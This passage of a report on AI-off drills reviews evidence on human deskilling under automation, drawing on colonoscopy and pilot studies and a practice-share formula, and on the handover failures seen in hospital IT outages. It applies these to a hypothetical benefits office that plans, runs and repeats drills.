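Gan and Gan use the same measure in a simulation of how an organisation decides how much human skill to keep. Practice and training cost money, skill fades without them, and undetected errors do harm. The simulated organisation foresees all of this, pays for all the harm itself and chooses whatever minimises its total expected cost. It has one of three automated checkers, which works for a long time before it fails.

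| Automated checker | Share of routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

With the best checker, the organisation catches 99.3% of errors while the checker works and 21.5% when the checker first fails. People with no training for the task would catch about 13%. These figures come from the simulation, and nobody has measured them in a real organisation.

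When a checker already catches nearly everything, a more skilled human prevents few additional errors, so the simulated organisation has less reason to pay for practice. Over a long history of working and failed periods, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the worst. During failures, however, the organisation with the best checker misses 41.3%, compared with 23.0% for the one with the worst. A manager who looked only at the yearly average would see no reason to worry about failures.

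If the organisation must always be able to catch at least half of errors without the checker, it pays about 15% more with the best checker. It pays nothing extra with the other two because it already keeps enough skill with them. It can also be more cautious when the checker fails. Accepting 20% false alarms instead of 5% raises the share of errors caught from 21.5% to 50.6% with no change in skill. In the benefits office, this would mean holding or refusing many more valid claims while a backlog is building.

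The percentages depend on the costs and rates of forgetting that Gan and Gan chose. The direction of the result also depends on the assumption that skill and the checker are substitutes, meaning each is worth less when the other is good. An expert may get more out of a tool than a novice does, in which case a better tool could make skill more valuable. Still, the simulation shows that an organisation can lose most of its unaided skill without anybody making a mistake, which is a reason to test staff without the AI even when results with it are excellent.

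### Keeping skill in reserve

Retraining people if the AI failed, as managers may propose, would take time, and people who are no longer practising would continue to forget in the meantime.

Gan and Gan work out how much extra skill an organisation would need at the start. They measure skill as the square of d', minus what people without task-specific training would score. Suppose the organisation needs a skill of 1, loses 10% each period, and must wait four periods before new training helps. If it starts with 1, its skill falls to 0.90, then 0.81, then 0.729 before the training takes effect. To still have 1 at that last point, it must start with 1 divided by 0.729, or 1.372.

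If untrained people would score 0.25, an office that catches 50% of ineligible claims with a 5% false-alarm rate has a skill score of 2.46. After three periods of forgetting, it would catch about 41%. To keep catching at least 50% throughout, it would need a score of 3.37 on the day the AI fails, enough to catch about 60% that day.

The 10% loss and the four periods are made up, and a period could be a week or a year. The calculation also assumes that people learn nothing during the outage. That seems too pessimistic for a benefits office, where clerks would decide claims all day and might well improve. The assumption fits better where people rarely see the errors they need to catch, or get no feedback when they miss one. The reserve can also be smaller if trainees are about to qualify or if the AI will be back before the training would have helped.

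### Doctors who worked without AI on some days

The best-known measurement of people working without an AI they normally use comes from colonoscopy. A doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI system can mark suspected growths on the screen as the camera moves.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four centres in Poland that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. After that, the system came on automatically on some dates and stayed off on others, so every few days the doctors did something like a partial AI-off drill with real patients.

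The researchers compared 795 examinations from roughly the three months before the AI arrived with 648 examinations done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the AI arrived, when doctors were still getting used to it. The share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

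Nobody knows how many of the patients had adenomas, so this share is not a hit rate. If fewer of the later patients had them, the share would have fallen even if the doctors were as skilled as ever. The mix of patients may have changed, because Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022. This freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Even with the AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than before the AI was introduced, though that difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors' unaided performance had declined, and that earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI by comparing it with such doctors. However, a change in the patients would explain the same numbers.

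The doctors may also have hurried, because they were seeing far more patients. The study has no data on how long they spent looking. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls, as one would expect if those rates had been unusually high by luck. The average number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, so the study doesn't show that doctors missed more of the most dangerous growths.

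Other researchers soon challenged the study's causal interpretation. Bauer (2026) reports in *The Institutional Window* that the study now carries a correction restoring a variable missing from the original analysis. In a letter with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may shift their attention to other parts of the examination when a tool reliably handles one part. They consider this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when the tool is absent or wrong. They propose regular "AI-off practice" and separate audits of performance with and without AI. In a reply printed with the letter, the study's team call their work hypothesis-generating and ask for rigorous trials.

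*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in this study. A larger trial in Norway has since found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

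| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse once they no longer had the AI. For the experienced doctors, the results are consistent with a fall to about 23%, but probably not with one as steep as in Poland. The less experienced doctors are harder to judge because they had, on average, about 17 months more practice by the last phase, which could have hidden a loss. Three of them also did 25 examinations or fewer in that phase.

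Both studies may be right, because they measured doctors at different times after using AI. The Polish doctors worked without AI between days of using it, much as staff would on the first day of an outage. Most of the Norwegian study's last phase took place some time after the AI was removed. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once people stop using AI. If so, their average over the whole phase could hide a poor first week. An AI-off drill could test this by giving people seeded cases on the first day and again two weeks later.

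*Reply to Henry and East* (2026), by the researchers behind a third study, reports that doctors' detection also held up in examinations without AI, though they used it in others. The researchers acknowledge that unmeasured differences between patients may have affected their results. Pedersen and colleagues add that the study lasted three years, long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons.

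The evidence for lost skill in colonoscopy is therefore weaker than it appears from the Polish figures alone. It may also be a poor guide to office work. A doctor using AI still guides the camera, watches the screen and decides what to remove, so she keeps practising most of the job. A clerk who approves AI-written drafts no longer does most of the job and could lose more skill.

### What pilots forget

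Airline pilots have relied on automation for much longer than doctors have, and Gan and Gan summarise two studies of how this affects pilots. *The retention of manual flying skills in the automated cockpit* (Casner and colleagues, 2014), a simulator study, found that pilots who rely on automation keep their ability to handle the controls better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. This fits a broader finding that, without practice, people lose cognitive skills and accuracy faster than physical skills.

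The distinction is worrying for an office because almost everything a clerk does without AI is thinking, such as working out which rule applies and noticing that two documents disagree. She may fill in a form as fluently as ever but choose the wrong rule. Someone watching her would see nothing wrong, and only a test with known answers would reveal the mistake.

In *Flying the needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a precision landing approach by hand. Recent flight practice predicted their performance better than total flying experience or the time since flight school. This fits Bainbridge's warning that experienced people lose skill when they stop practising. The study doesn't prove that practice caused the better performance, since pilots who fly well by hand may choose to do it more often.

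Practice helps only if people do it. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator, encouraged airlines to include manual flying in normal operations. Gan and Gan report that in 2016 government auditors found the regulator poorly placed to determine how often pilots flew manually. An office that asks clerks to decide some claims without AI should log which clerks did so and for which types of claim.

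### How much work people must keep for themselves

Bauer gives a formula for the minimum amount of practice, which he credits to work by Singh and colleagues published the same year:

h = γ / (φπ + γ)

- h is the smallest share of cases that people must work through themselves to stop their skill from declining.
- γ (gamma) is the rate at which skill fades on the work they leave to the AI.
- φ (phi) is the rate at which they learn when they work through a case where the AI fails.
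- π (pi) is the share of cases in which the AI fails.

The formula comes from setting the rate at which people gain skill equal to the rate at which they lose it, then solving for h, the share of cases they work on. The AI fails in a fraction π of those cases, so people gain skill at a rate of φπh. They leave the remaining share, 1 − h, to the AI and lose skill at a rate of γ(1 − h).

Suppose γ is 0.1 and φ is 1. If the AI fails in 10% of cases, h is 0.1 divided by 0.2, so people must do 50% of the work. If it fails in 1%, h is 0.1 divided by 0.11, so they must do 91%. The better the AI is, the more work people have to do themselves to stay competent, which Bauer calls the reliability paradox. The benefits office would have to decide 30 of its 60 hourly claims by hand in the first case and about 55 in the second. Its 20 clerks can manage only 30 an hour, so in the second case they couldn't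 keep up their skill even if they did nothing else.

This result depends on the assumption that people learn only when the AI fails. Bauer tests that assumption by extending his formula so that people also learn from cases the AI gets right. The table applies the extended formula to the same example.

| How much a case the AI gets right teaches, compared with a failure | Share people must do if the AI fails in 10% of cases | Share people must do if the AI fails in 1% of cases |
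|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 91% |
| A tenth as much | 34% | 48% |
| Half as much | 15% | 17% |
| Just as much | 9% | 9% |

As Bauer points out, the paradox disappears only in the last row. But it hardly matters in practice by the third row, where a tenfold improvement in the AI adds about one percentage point to the work people must do. How much people learn from ordinary cases therefore matters much more than how often the AI fails.

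Bauer thinks they learn little. He cites an experiment in which inexperienced readers of breast scans gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time, but only 19.8% when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The experiment shows how strongly people can defer to an AI, but it doesn't measure what they learn from checking one. It also has little bearing on a clerk who decides a claim with the AI off. She has to find and apply the rule herself, whether or not the AI would have been right, and she can learn from the case if somebody then tells her whether she was correct.

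Other evidence also counts against the assumption. In *Flying the needles*, the pilots who had flown more recently performed better, and most flying is routine. The customer support agents who kept their faster pace when their AI assistant went down had probably learned from its good suggestions. People therefore probably learn a fair amount from ordinary cases when they do the work themselves, and less when they only approve the AI's drafts.

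Bauer's figures for real occupations call for the same caution, because he chose the underlying rates to be plausible and did not estimate them from data. He calculates that to keep their skills, people would have to do 75% of the work themselves in software development and 92% in radiology. If a case the AI gets right teaches half as much as one it gets wrong, his figure for radiology drops to 67%.

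Even with a correct h, the office would learn only how to stop its skill from declining. Clerks who catch too few ineligible claims today would go on catching too few. The formula also leaves out training on invented cases. If clerks learn most from the AI's failures, the office can collect old failures or plant new ones, and review them with the clerks afterwards, rather than wait for failures to occur.

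An office could measure the effect of practice directly by choosing ten of its 20 clerks at random to work one day a week without AI, with feedback on their decisions, while the other ten used it every day. After six months, each clerk would judge ten ineligible and ten eligible claims without AI, which would take about two working days. The trial would detect only a large effect. If the clerks who had practised caught 50% of ineligible claims at a 5% false-alarm rate, the others would have to catch fewer than about 25% before the office could be reasonably sure that the difference wasn't chance. To detect a smaller effect, several offices would have to run the same trial and combine their results.

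## Failures in handing work from the AI to people and back

In a handover, tasks, information and authority pass from the AI to people, or back, and any of them can fail to transfer. A clerk who has kept all her skills can still leave a claimant waiting if she doesn't know that she is now responsible for the claim.

For example, a woman who has lost her job might apply to the benefits office at 8:57 for help with her rent. By 9:00 the AI has read her tenancy agreement and payslips, emailed her to ask for a bank statement and begun to draft a decision. A technician then withdraws the AI. Her claim can now go wrong in at least seven ways.

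| Failure | What an observer sees | Record that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody declares the loss | Some clerks refresh their screens while others have started by hand | Time from the AI's last response to the declaration |
| Nobody has authority | The supervisor knows that the AI has failed but telephones one manager after another | Time from the first report to a supervisor to the declaration, and the call log |
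| The contact list, guidance or login depends on the failed system | Clerks know what they need but can't open it | Failed logins, and the time when somebody first opens the guidance |
| Nobody can read the AI's half-finished work | A clerk rereads every document, or asks the claimant for something the AI has already requested | Time from opening the claim to the first new entry, and repeated letters to one claimant |
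| The procedure assumes AI output | A clerk reaches a decision but the form won't accept it | Rejected forms, and blank or identical entries in the field for the AI's score |
| The people who knew the manual method have left | A queue forms at one colleague's desk | The observer's count of questions, and completion times for each clerk |
| Two people do the same case, or neither does | Two clerks have the same claim open, or each thinks the other has it | Claim numbers with two decisions, or with no owner and no entry since 9:00 |

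Software or an observer should keep these records, because busy staff often don't. Larsen, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Continuing Patient Care during Electronic Health Record Downtime*, studied an American hospital where ransomware shut down every computer system for about 48 hours, and technicians restored them one by one over the next 48. The laboratory's procedure required staff to write down when they reported each test result, but they rarely did, so the researchers could time only the period from a sample's arrival to the printing of its result. At a second hospital, the paper records were too incomplete to use.

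Printed results took longer than usual for 11 of the 15 kinds of test. The paper reports an average increase of 62%, but only for those 11. The average across all 15, including the four that became faster, is about 39%. Neither figure covers the handover of results to doctors, and in interviews staff described delays of several hours. Most of the delay may have gone unrecorded because of the missing timestamps.

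### Deciding that the AI has gone

An intensive care unit at King's College Hospital in London lost its electronic charts for eight hours without warning. The unit's written plan had two fallbacks. If the main server failed, staff could read an offline copy of the charts on any computer on the network. If the whole network failed, they could print the charts from designated backup computers.

The network then failed in some places but not others. Lalmahomed, West and colleagues (2019), in an abstract for the *39th International Symposium on Intensive Care and Emergency Medicine*, report that this partial failure and the lack of a general hospital plan delayed the diagnosis of the fault, made the offline copy less reliable and delayed the switch to paper. The unit had tested its plan from end to end, but the tests missed many of the problems that the real failure exposed. The abstract covers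 one failure in one unit and gives no times for the delays.

A plan for AI outages can have the same weakness if it sends clerks to a backup model when one supplier fails and to manual work when both fail. The clerk with the rent claim can't tell whether one supplier or both have failed. A rule based on what she can see would be simpler. For example, she could start manual work when no draft has arrived for ten minutes, by which time about ten new claims will be waiting.

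Somebody also needs the authority to apply the rule. *What Goes Up, Must Come Down* (Lyon, Jones and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure for a Sydney health district with four hospitals and 14,000 staff. Departments wait for formal notice from executives so that they all switch to paper together. Everyone then logs out of the record system, even if it still works for them. This makes sense in a hospital, where a pharmacist watching a screen could miss a prescription written on paper.

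The drawback is that every ward has to wait if the executive doesn't answer the phone. ASPR TRACIE's *Information Technology Failures/Cyber Incidents*, a US government guide for hospitals, recommends authorizing computer staff to shut down even major systems as soon as they suspect a problem. A benefits office could authorize each shift's supervisor, or a named deputy, to order a switch to manual work, and hold a drill on a day when the director is away.

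### Backups that nobody can use

Once the supervisor has declared the switch, the clerk needs the rulebook and a working login. Inspection teams at Yale New Haven Health checked similar backup equipment on hospital wards. Common faults included backup computers that someone had unplugged from their emergency power outlets, moved without telling the IT department, or left without important parts. Each fault is easy to fix on an ordinary day, but a ward that discovers one during an outage can't rely on its backup.

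A backup can also go out of date while it seems to work. The Sydney district gives each clinical area a computer with a copy of the last seven days of patient data. Staff check these computers daily, and Lyon and colleagues write that one in the district fails to update about once a week. A nurse who relied on it could give a dose that had since been changed. An old copy of the benefit rules would be just as dangerous, since a clerk could apply last year's income limit without noticing.

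People discover some dependencies only after they have started to respond to a failure. In a case from *When disasters strike the emergency department*, a hardware fault disabled several systems at a 1,065-bed hospital at 10:30 on a Friday morning in January 2018. Staff later discovered that printing and the internal system for alerting employees had also failed. The hospital stopped admitting emergency patients from 4:30 to 9:30 p.m. that day, the first such closure in its history.

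Printers would normally still work when an AI fails, but staff could lose access to guidance. Clerks who usually look up rules by asking a chatbot may not know where the rulebook is, and the chatbot may fail too if it runs on models from the same supplier as the failed AI. ASPR TRACIE's guide advises hospitals to store copies of their forms on separate drives as well as on the network. A benefits office can do the same with its rules and telephone numbers, and have a recent recruit try to find them.

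The system that people depend on may also belong to another organisation. *What are the implications for patient safety and experience of a major healthcare IT breakdown?* follows the effects on patients of a 2016 fault that stopped two large English teaching hospitals from transferring test results electronically for three weeks. The fault affected the laboratory system of the hospital that did the other's testing. Similarly, the benefits office may find that the rent assessments it gets from the housing department come from an AI that has just failed.

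### Work the AI left half done

When a clerk takes over a rent claim from the AI, the case database contains the tenancy agreement and payslips, but it may not show that the AI has read them, which checks it has finished, or that it has emailed to ask for a bank statement. She can start again, which is slow but safe, or trust a half-written draft whose last checks may never have run. If she doesn't know about the email, she will probably ask for the bank statement again.

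The AI could prevent this by adding a line to the case database after each step, such as "payslips read, income check passed, bank statement requested at 8:59". The line has to be written before the failure, because nobody can ask the AI for it afterwards. At King's, transferring prescriptions by hand took a long time and led to errors. It also occupied the computer team, who were presumably needed for other work during the outage.

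If the form still requires the AI's risk score, the clerk can't submit her decision without one. She may enter an arbitrary number, such as 50, to get past the box. That keeps claims moving but leaves invented scores in the database, which someone may later use to choose claims for investigation or to train the next model. A form for manual work should let her select "no AI score" and give her own reason.

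Paper procedures can fail for equally mundane reasons. Aspirus Health, a hospital group based in Wisconsin, held five regional tabletop exercises and found that single-sheet paper forms wouldn't work because several departments needed a copy of each order. A nursing executive says in Becker's Hospital Review's *When systems go dark* that about 55% of the gaps Aspirus identified were in how people worked rather than in its computers. The article is sponsored and doesn't explain how Aspirus counted the gaps, so the percentage supports little more than the conclusion that the IT department couldn't have fixed the plan alone.

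Other departments may also keep sending work at a rate that only the automation can handle. The laboratory in the ransomware study could process about 6,000 tests an hour, of which only 15%, or 900, needed a person. During the shutdown every test needed a person, but doctors and nurses kept ordering the full range of tests. Managers of the benefits office should therefore let the departments that refer claims to it know when the AI is off, and ask them which claims can wait.

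### Asking the few who remember

A discussion at Aspirus was enough to reveal that many staff had never practised with paper records and that newer clinicians often lacked skills such as checking a paper chart. Aspirus has since added paper records to its training for new staff. A new nurse documents care on paper while her supervisor documents the same care on the computer, and then they swap. An office could train clerks the same way, with one deciding a claim by hand while the other uses the AI.

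In the ransomware study, nurses said they had received no formal training for downtime and relied on senior colleagues who had worked before electronic records. The senior nurses became overloaded because they had to answer everyone else's questions while caring for their own patients.

The same thing could happen in the benefits office. Suppose only two of its 20 clerks decided claims before the office adopted AI, and each of the other 18 asks them one five-minute question an hour. The questions take 90 minutes, so each of the two spends 45 minutes of every hour answering them. That leaves the people best able to decide claims only 15 minutes an hour to do so, and after they retire, the other clerks will have nobody to ask.

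When nobody remembers the method, people improvise. Some hospital staff knew only half the steps of a procedure and made up something "close enough" for the rest, and the next shift had to work out what they had done. Observers should write down these improvisations without assuming they are mistakes. A clerk's quicker way to check rent may be worth adding to the official procedure, or it may leave out the check for forged agreements.

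ASPR TRACIE's guide suggests asking retired clerks, nurses and doctors to help write downtime procedures and to work during an outage. Retired staff could also help a benefits office, if it keeps their phone numbers outside the system that might fail and tells them which rules have changed since they left.

### Two clerks or none

If the AI normally assigns claims, staff who lose the AI also lose the list of who is doing what. Two clerks may then work on the same rent claim, because one took it from the top of the queue and the other from a list of urgent cases. Or the first clerk may put the claim aside until a bank statement arrives, and nobody looks for the statement after she goes home.

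Shift changes make this worse. At King's, the day team handed over to the night team during the downtime, and key information about patients and events was lost. Lalmahomed and colleagues conclude that the approaching handover should have prompted an earlier switch to paper. Some information also went missing at handovers in the larger Sydney hospitals, which had nobody assigned to support the wards overnight.

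A simple shared list that gives each claim's owner and next step prevents most lost and duplicated work. The office can check the list by counting. In the eight-hour drill described earlier, 480 claims arrived and the clerks correctly completed 240, so 240 should be waiting. If the office can find only 236, four claims are missing. If the clerks issued 244 correct decisions on 240 different claims, four of those decisions were duplicates. The office needs to compare claim numbers as well as totals, because with four duplicates and four missing claims the totals would still add up to 480.

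### Which hospital faults apply to AI

Some of the hospitals' worst problems would not occur in a benefits office that loses only its AI and keeps its case database.

In *Implications of electronic health record downtime*, Larsen, Fong and colleagues (2017) searched 80,381 safety reports filed by staff and found 76 that explicitly described an event linked to downtime, when the electronic records were unavailable. According to Davis, in *Patient safety jeopardized by EHR downtime, JAMIA says*, the reports came from a large American health system over three years and included planned downtimes. Nearly half of the 76 (37) concerned laboratory orders and results, and 11 concerned ordering or giving medicines. The incidents often involved problems identifying patients or passing on clinical information.

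In 35 of the 76 reports, staff had no downtime procedure or didn't follow it. In another 21, staff successfully followed one and an incident happened anyway, so having a written procedure and training people to follow it would not have been enough in those cases. These counts don't measure how risky a downtime is, because staff don't report every incident and don't always mention the computers when they do. Laboratory tests may also dominate the list simply because hospitals order so many.

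| Fault in a hospital downtime | Would it occur if only the AI failed? |
|---|---|
| Staff can't identify a patient or see her history | Usually not, because the records remain available. It could occur if the AI matches incoming documents to people |
| Test results don't reach the doctor | Only if the AI sorts or forwards them |
| Printers, pagers or telephones stop working | Not normally |
| Staff copy records onto paper and make mistakes | Much less, because they can still type into the usual database |
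| Automatic safety warnings disappear | Yes, if the AI produced them |
| Staff can't tell whether the system has failed | Yes |
| Staff don't know what the system had already done | Yes, especially if the AI sends letters or changes records itself |

The extreme case is a loss of electricity. *When the lights went out* describes how some Portuguese hospitals lost even their internal paging during the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. An organisation should also prepare for a power cut, but in a separate exercise.

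Missing warnings deserve more attention in an AI-off drill than in a hospital downtime. Lyon and colleagues note that paper forms lack the electronic system's safeguards for high-risk drugs such as insulin, but a nurse filling in a paper form at least knows that she is not using the computer. A clerk working without AI sees the usual screen and may take the absence of a fraud warning as a sign that the claim is sound. The screen should show that the AI has not checked the claim.

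### Returning the work to the AI

The clerk approves the rent claim that morning without seeing the email about the bank statement. The woman sends the statement at noon. When the AI comes back at 5 p.m., its queue still lists her claim as waiting for that document. It reads the statement and drafts a second award, and a tired clerk approves it. The office has now paid her twice and will probably ask for the money back after she has spent it.

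To prevent this, staff have to reconcile the manual records with the AI's queue before the AI resumes work. They remove the finished claims, mark each half-finished claim with the name of the clerk responsible for it, and cancel any letters the AI was due to send about either group. The payment system should also refuse a second payment for the same claim and period, whoever approves it. Programmers call an operation idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. Idempotent payments protect claimants even when somebody reconciles the records incorrectly.

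Sydney's health district tested its procedure for returning to electronic records in May 2022, when it switched them off for about eight hours from 10 p.m. on a Friday. That night, 86 people arrived at its emergency departments and nurses gave roughly 2,700 doses of medicine, an estimate based on a similar night in June. The incident manager was to announce the return, in consultation with executives, only after rigorous testing. Pairs of doctors and pharmacists then went through the wards' paper charts and entered the changes into the electronic records. The district allows two to three hours for a ward that uses many medicines and 30 to 45 minutes for one that uses fewer. Each ward was supposed to keep using paper until its pair had finished.

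The whole return took up to six hours, and the district reported no major incidents. But some staff started using the electronic records before being told to and had to enter their information again. Others stopped using the paper medication charts too early. If a ward is using two charts, one nurse may give a dose that another has already given, though Lyon and colleagues don't report that this happened. They were describing their own procedure, and the downtime was planned for a quiet time with extra staff.

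The benefits office would have less to copy, because its clerks typed their decisions into the usual database. It would also have to check the AI before trusting it again. After a real outage, the supplier may have restored a different version of the model, or the office's own instructions to it may be missing. The AI may also have failed because of a fault that is still there.

The drill provides a ready-made test of the AI, which can process the 240 claims that clerks have decided correctly by hand, without sending anything out. If 2% of its drafts are normally wrong, the office should expect about five wrong drafts. Ten or more would occur by chance in only about one in 40 tests, so that result would justify keeping the AI off while somebody investigates. If only three of the 240 applicants were self-employed, the test could easily miss a fault that affects only that group, but seeded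 cases can fill such gaps.

If the AI passes, the office can first run it in advisory mode, where it can't send letters or change records. The clerk makes her own decision before she sees the AI's draft, so she is less likely to approve a bad draft simply because it is in front of her. A checker looks at any disagreement between the clerk and the AI.

This caution delays recovery. The earlier six-hour estimate for clearing the backlog assumed that the office would return to its full rate at once. Suppose instead that staff spend five minutes reconciling each of the 240 finished claims, which takes 20 clerks an hour, and that two hours in advisory mode follow.

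| Working hours after the AI comes back | What the office does | Claims waiting at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 1 | Reconciles records and completes no claims | 300 |
| Hours 2 and 3 | Decides 30 claims an hour in advisory mode | 360 |
| Hours 4 to 12 | Completes 100 claims an hour with the AI | 0 |

Clearing the backlog now takes 12 working hours instead of six. Managers will be tempted to skip the checks, which may be reasonable for a harmless task such as summarising meetings. The office could also save time by preparing the reconciliation during the drill and by returning some clerks to normal work before others. Two hours is an arbitrary choice, and it yields only 60 comparisons, which would reveal a gross fault but probably not a rare one.

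### Ending the drill after the return

If observers leave when the AI comes back at 5 p.m., they will record the rent claim as a success, because the clerk reached a correct decision in the morning and the second payment has not gone out yet. In Sydney, observers who left when the electronic records returned would have missed up to six hours of work, including the early logins and much of the confusion over paper charts.

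ASPR TRACIE's guide advises hospitals to keep their emergency command team in place after the computers come back, because problems can appear even after a short interruption. After a long outage, entering the paper records can take weeks or months. The guide also recommends deciding early, ideally before any outage, which information staff will enter and how. An office that puts off this decision until the AI is running again may find that each clerk has kept different notes.

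The benefits office should count the drill as over only when the AI has its normal authority back, every claim from that day has either one decision or one named owner, and the backlog has returned to its usual size. Someone should check for duplicates again after the next payment run, since some won't show until then. The office can test its safeguards by leaving a fake claim in the AI's queue and having a clerk complete it by hand. If a second decision appears after the AI returns, the reconciliation has failed, but no real claimant has been paid twice.

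A drill that ends early under the stop rule needs the same care. Clerks will have half-finished claims when the AI returns, and unless someone has told them to finish those claims themselves, the clerk and the AI may both work on the same claim. The AI may also fail again soon after it returns, as the record system in Sweden did soon after its update. Once an office can manage a single return, it could prepare for this by withdrawing the AI again an hour later, while clerks are still reconciling the first set of claims.

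## What repeating the drill adds

A first AI-off drill often finds one serious fault and little else. The steps of a handover happen in order, so staff who get stuck at an early step never reach the later ones. Any faults in those later steps stay hidden until someone fixes the first fault.

### Faults hidden behind other faults

Suppose the benefits office runs the same drill in January, April and July, from 1:00 to 3:00 p.m., with a shift change at 2:00. The AI still handles urgent claims, and 60 other claims arrive each hour. The stop rule ends the drill if the backlog reaches 90 claims.

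In January, the clerks can't log in to the screen for manual decisions because their passwords have expired. They haven't used the screen since the AI arrived. The backlog reaches 90 at 2:30 and the drill ends. The shift change seems to go smoothly, because nobody has a half-finished claim to hand over.

By April every clerk has a working login. They start with renewals, which take about 20 minutes, and finish the first ones at 1:40. The office requires a clerk to approve every draft. That rule was clear when the AI wrote the drafts, but now it's unclear whether clerks can approve their own, so they hold their decisions and stop opening new claims. At 2:15 a manager rules that a colleague must approve each decision, and the first correct one goes out at 2:20. The shift change again seems to go smoothly, since the morning clerks hand over only finished decisions.

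In July, the first correct decision goes out at 1:25, and the clerks complete 24 claims by 2:00. The morning shift then goes home with 15 claims half done and the next steps written on their own notepads. The afternoon clerks start 12 of these claims over, and nobody picks up the other three. In the second hour, the office completes only 12 claims.

| | January | April | July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logins | Expired | Work | Work |
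| Approval | Nobody gets this far | Unclear until 2:15 | Works |
| Shift change | Nothing to hand over | Only finished decisions to hand over | Fails for 15 claims |
| Time to manual | More than 90 minutes | 80 minutes | 25 minutes |

Each of the three drills revealed a serious fault, so a manager who only counted faults would see no progress. A worse mistake would be to fix the logins in January, hold no more drills and assume the office was ready.

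The office might have learned about the approval rule the same afternoon if an observer had recorded the login failure at 1:45 and a technician had then handed out working logins so the clerks could carry on. The office would have had to report its time to manual as more than 45 minutes, because it had received help. It could also have rehearsed the shift change separately, with a stack of invented half-finished claims.

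Google's disaster recovery tests followed a similar sequence. *Weathering the Unexpected*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that in the first exercise only one person found the emergency communications plan and joined the right conference call. In the next, more than 100 people found it, and the organisers discovered that the line could hold only 40 callers, a limit the first exercise could not have revealed. On another call, somebody put the line on hold, and the organisers learned that they needed a way to remove callers.

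The same thing happens in software. *The Evolution of Disaster Recovery at Meta* (Meta, 2023) describes a test that shuts down all the servers in one of the company's data-centre regions. In the first version, the program running the shutdown responded to its own shutdown signal and stopped before it had closed all the other services.

Fixing one problem can also create another. Knight, MacGloin and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Latent Threats Identified through an Embedded In Situ Simulation Program*, reviewed 201 emergencies simulated over seven years with staff of a children's intensive care unit in London. One simulation exposed problems in the response to catastrophic blood loss, and the hospital changed its protocol. When the team tested the response again, staff were unfamiliar with the new protocol and failed to order all the blood products the patient needed.

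A single exercise finds only a few faults, even when no fault hides another. *In-situ simulations to detect patient safety threats during in-hospital cardiac arrest*, by Stærk, Lauridsen and colleagues, reports almost one system error per unannounced simulation. Knight and colleagues found 44 hidden threats to patients in their simulations, or about one for every 4.6 sessions. These exercises tested emergency care with the computers working, so the rates don't apply to AI-off drills, but an office should also expect its first drill to miss many faults.

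### Comparing one drill with the next

To know whether it is improving, an office has to measure every drill the same way. It starts the clock when the AI is switched off and keeps the same standard for a correct result. If the benefit rules have changed since the last drill, the checker applies the new rules but treats small errors, such as a wrong reference in a letter, as before.

The office also has to record its staffing and the mix of claims, because a change in either can look like progress. Suppose that in April, as in the earlier example, 20 clerks complete 30 claims an hour from an equal mix of quick renewals and slower new claims. By October, each type of claim takes them 10% less time, but three-quarters of the claims they complete are renewals. They now complete 44 an hour, which looks like a 48% improvement. With April's mix they would have completed 33 an hour, a real improvement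 of 11%.

Seeded cases should be new each time, since clerks will remember a forged payslip that fooled them in January. The new cases should also be about as hard as the old ones. *Participation in EHR based simulation improves recognition of patient safety issues* tested trainee doctors on simulated patient records, and used a second case in which first-time participants noticed about as many safety problems as in the first. An office with two sets of cases can give half its clerks one set in January and the other in July, and reverse the order for the rest, so that any difference in difficulty largely cancels out.

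Drills should cover every shift over time, and each shift's results should be compared with its own earlier ones. *Hospital-wide cardiac arrest in situ simulation* (Bentley, Meshel and colleagues, 2022) reports on 74 unannounced simulations at a New York hospital, spread over different shifts and days. The team kept updating the scenarios to emphasise what earlier ones had taught, and found 106 distinct threats. Changing the scenarios helps find faults but makes results hard to compare over time. An office can find new faults and still compare results by keeping part of each drill fixed and varying the rest.

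Managers may prefer to hold drills at quiet times, and they may have good reasons. Bentley and colleagues agreed with the heads of each unit on "no-go" criteria for cancelling, moving or postponing a simulation. Such criteria protect patients, but they can also shift drills towards quiet times. An office can limit this by choosing dates at random and publishing how many drills it postponed and why. It will still have no results from days that were too busy for a drill.

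Making drills harder over the years also makes their results harder to compare. Meta's drills long assumed there would be hours of warning before a data centre lost power, and its *Lights Out, Systems On* (2026) introduces tests with no warning. An office that starts holding drills on days when its best supervisor is away may see its times get worse even if its clerks are improving. Repeating an easier drill now and then would show whether the clerks are improving.

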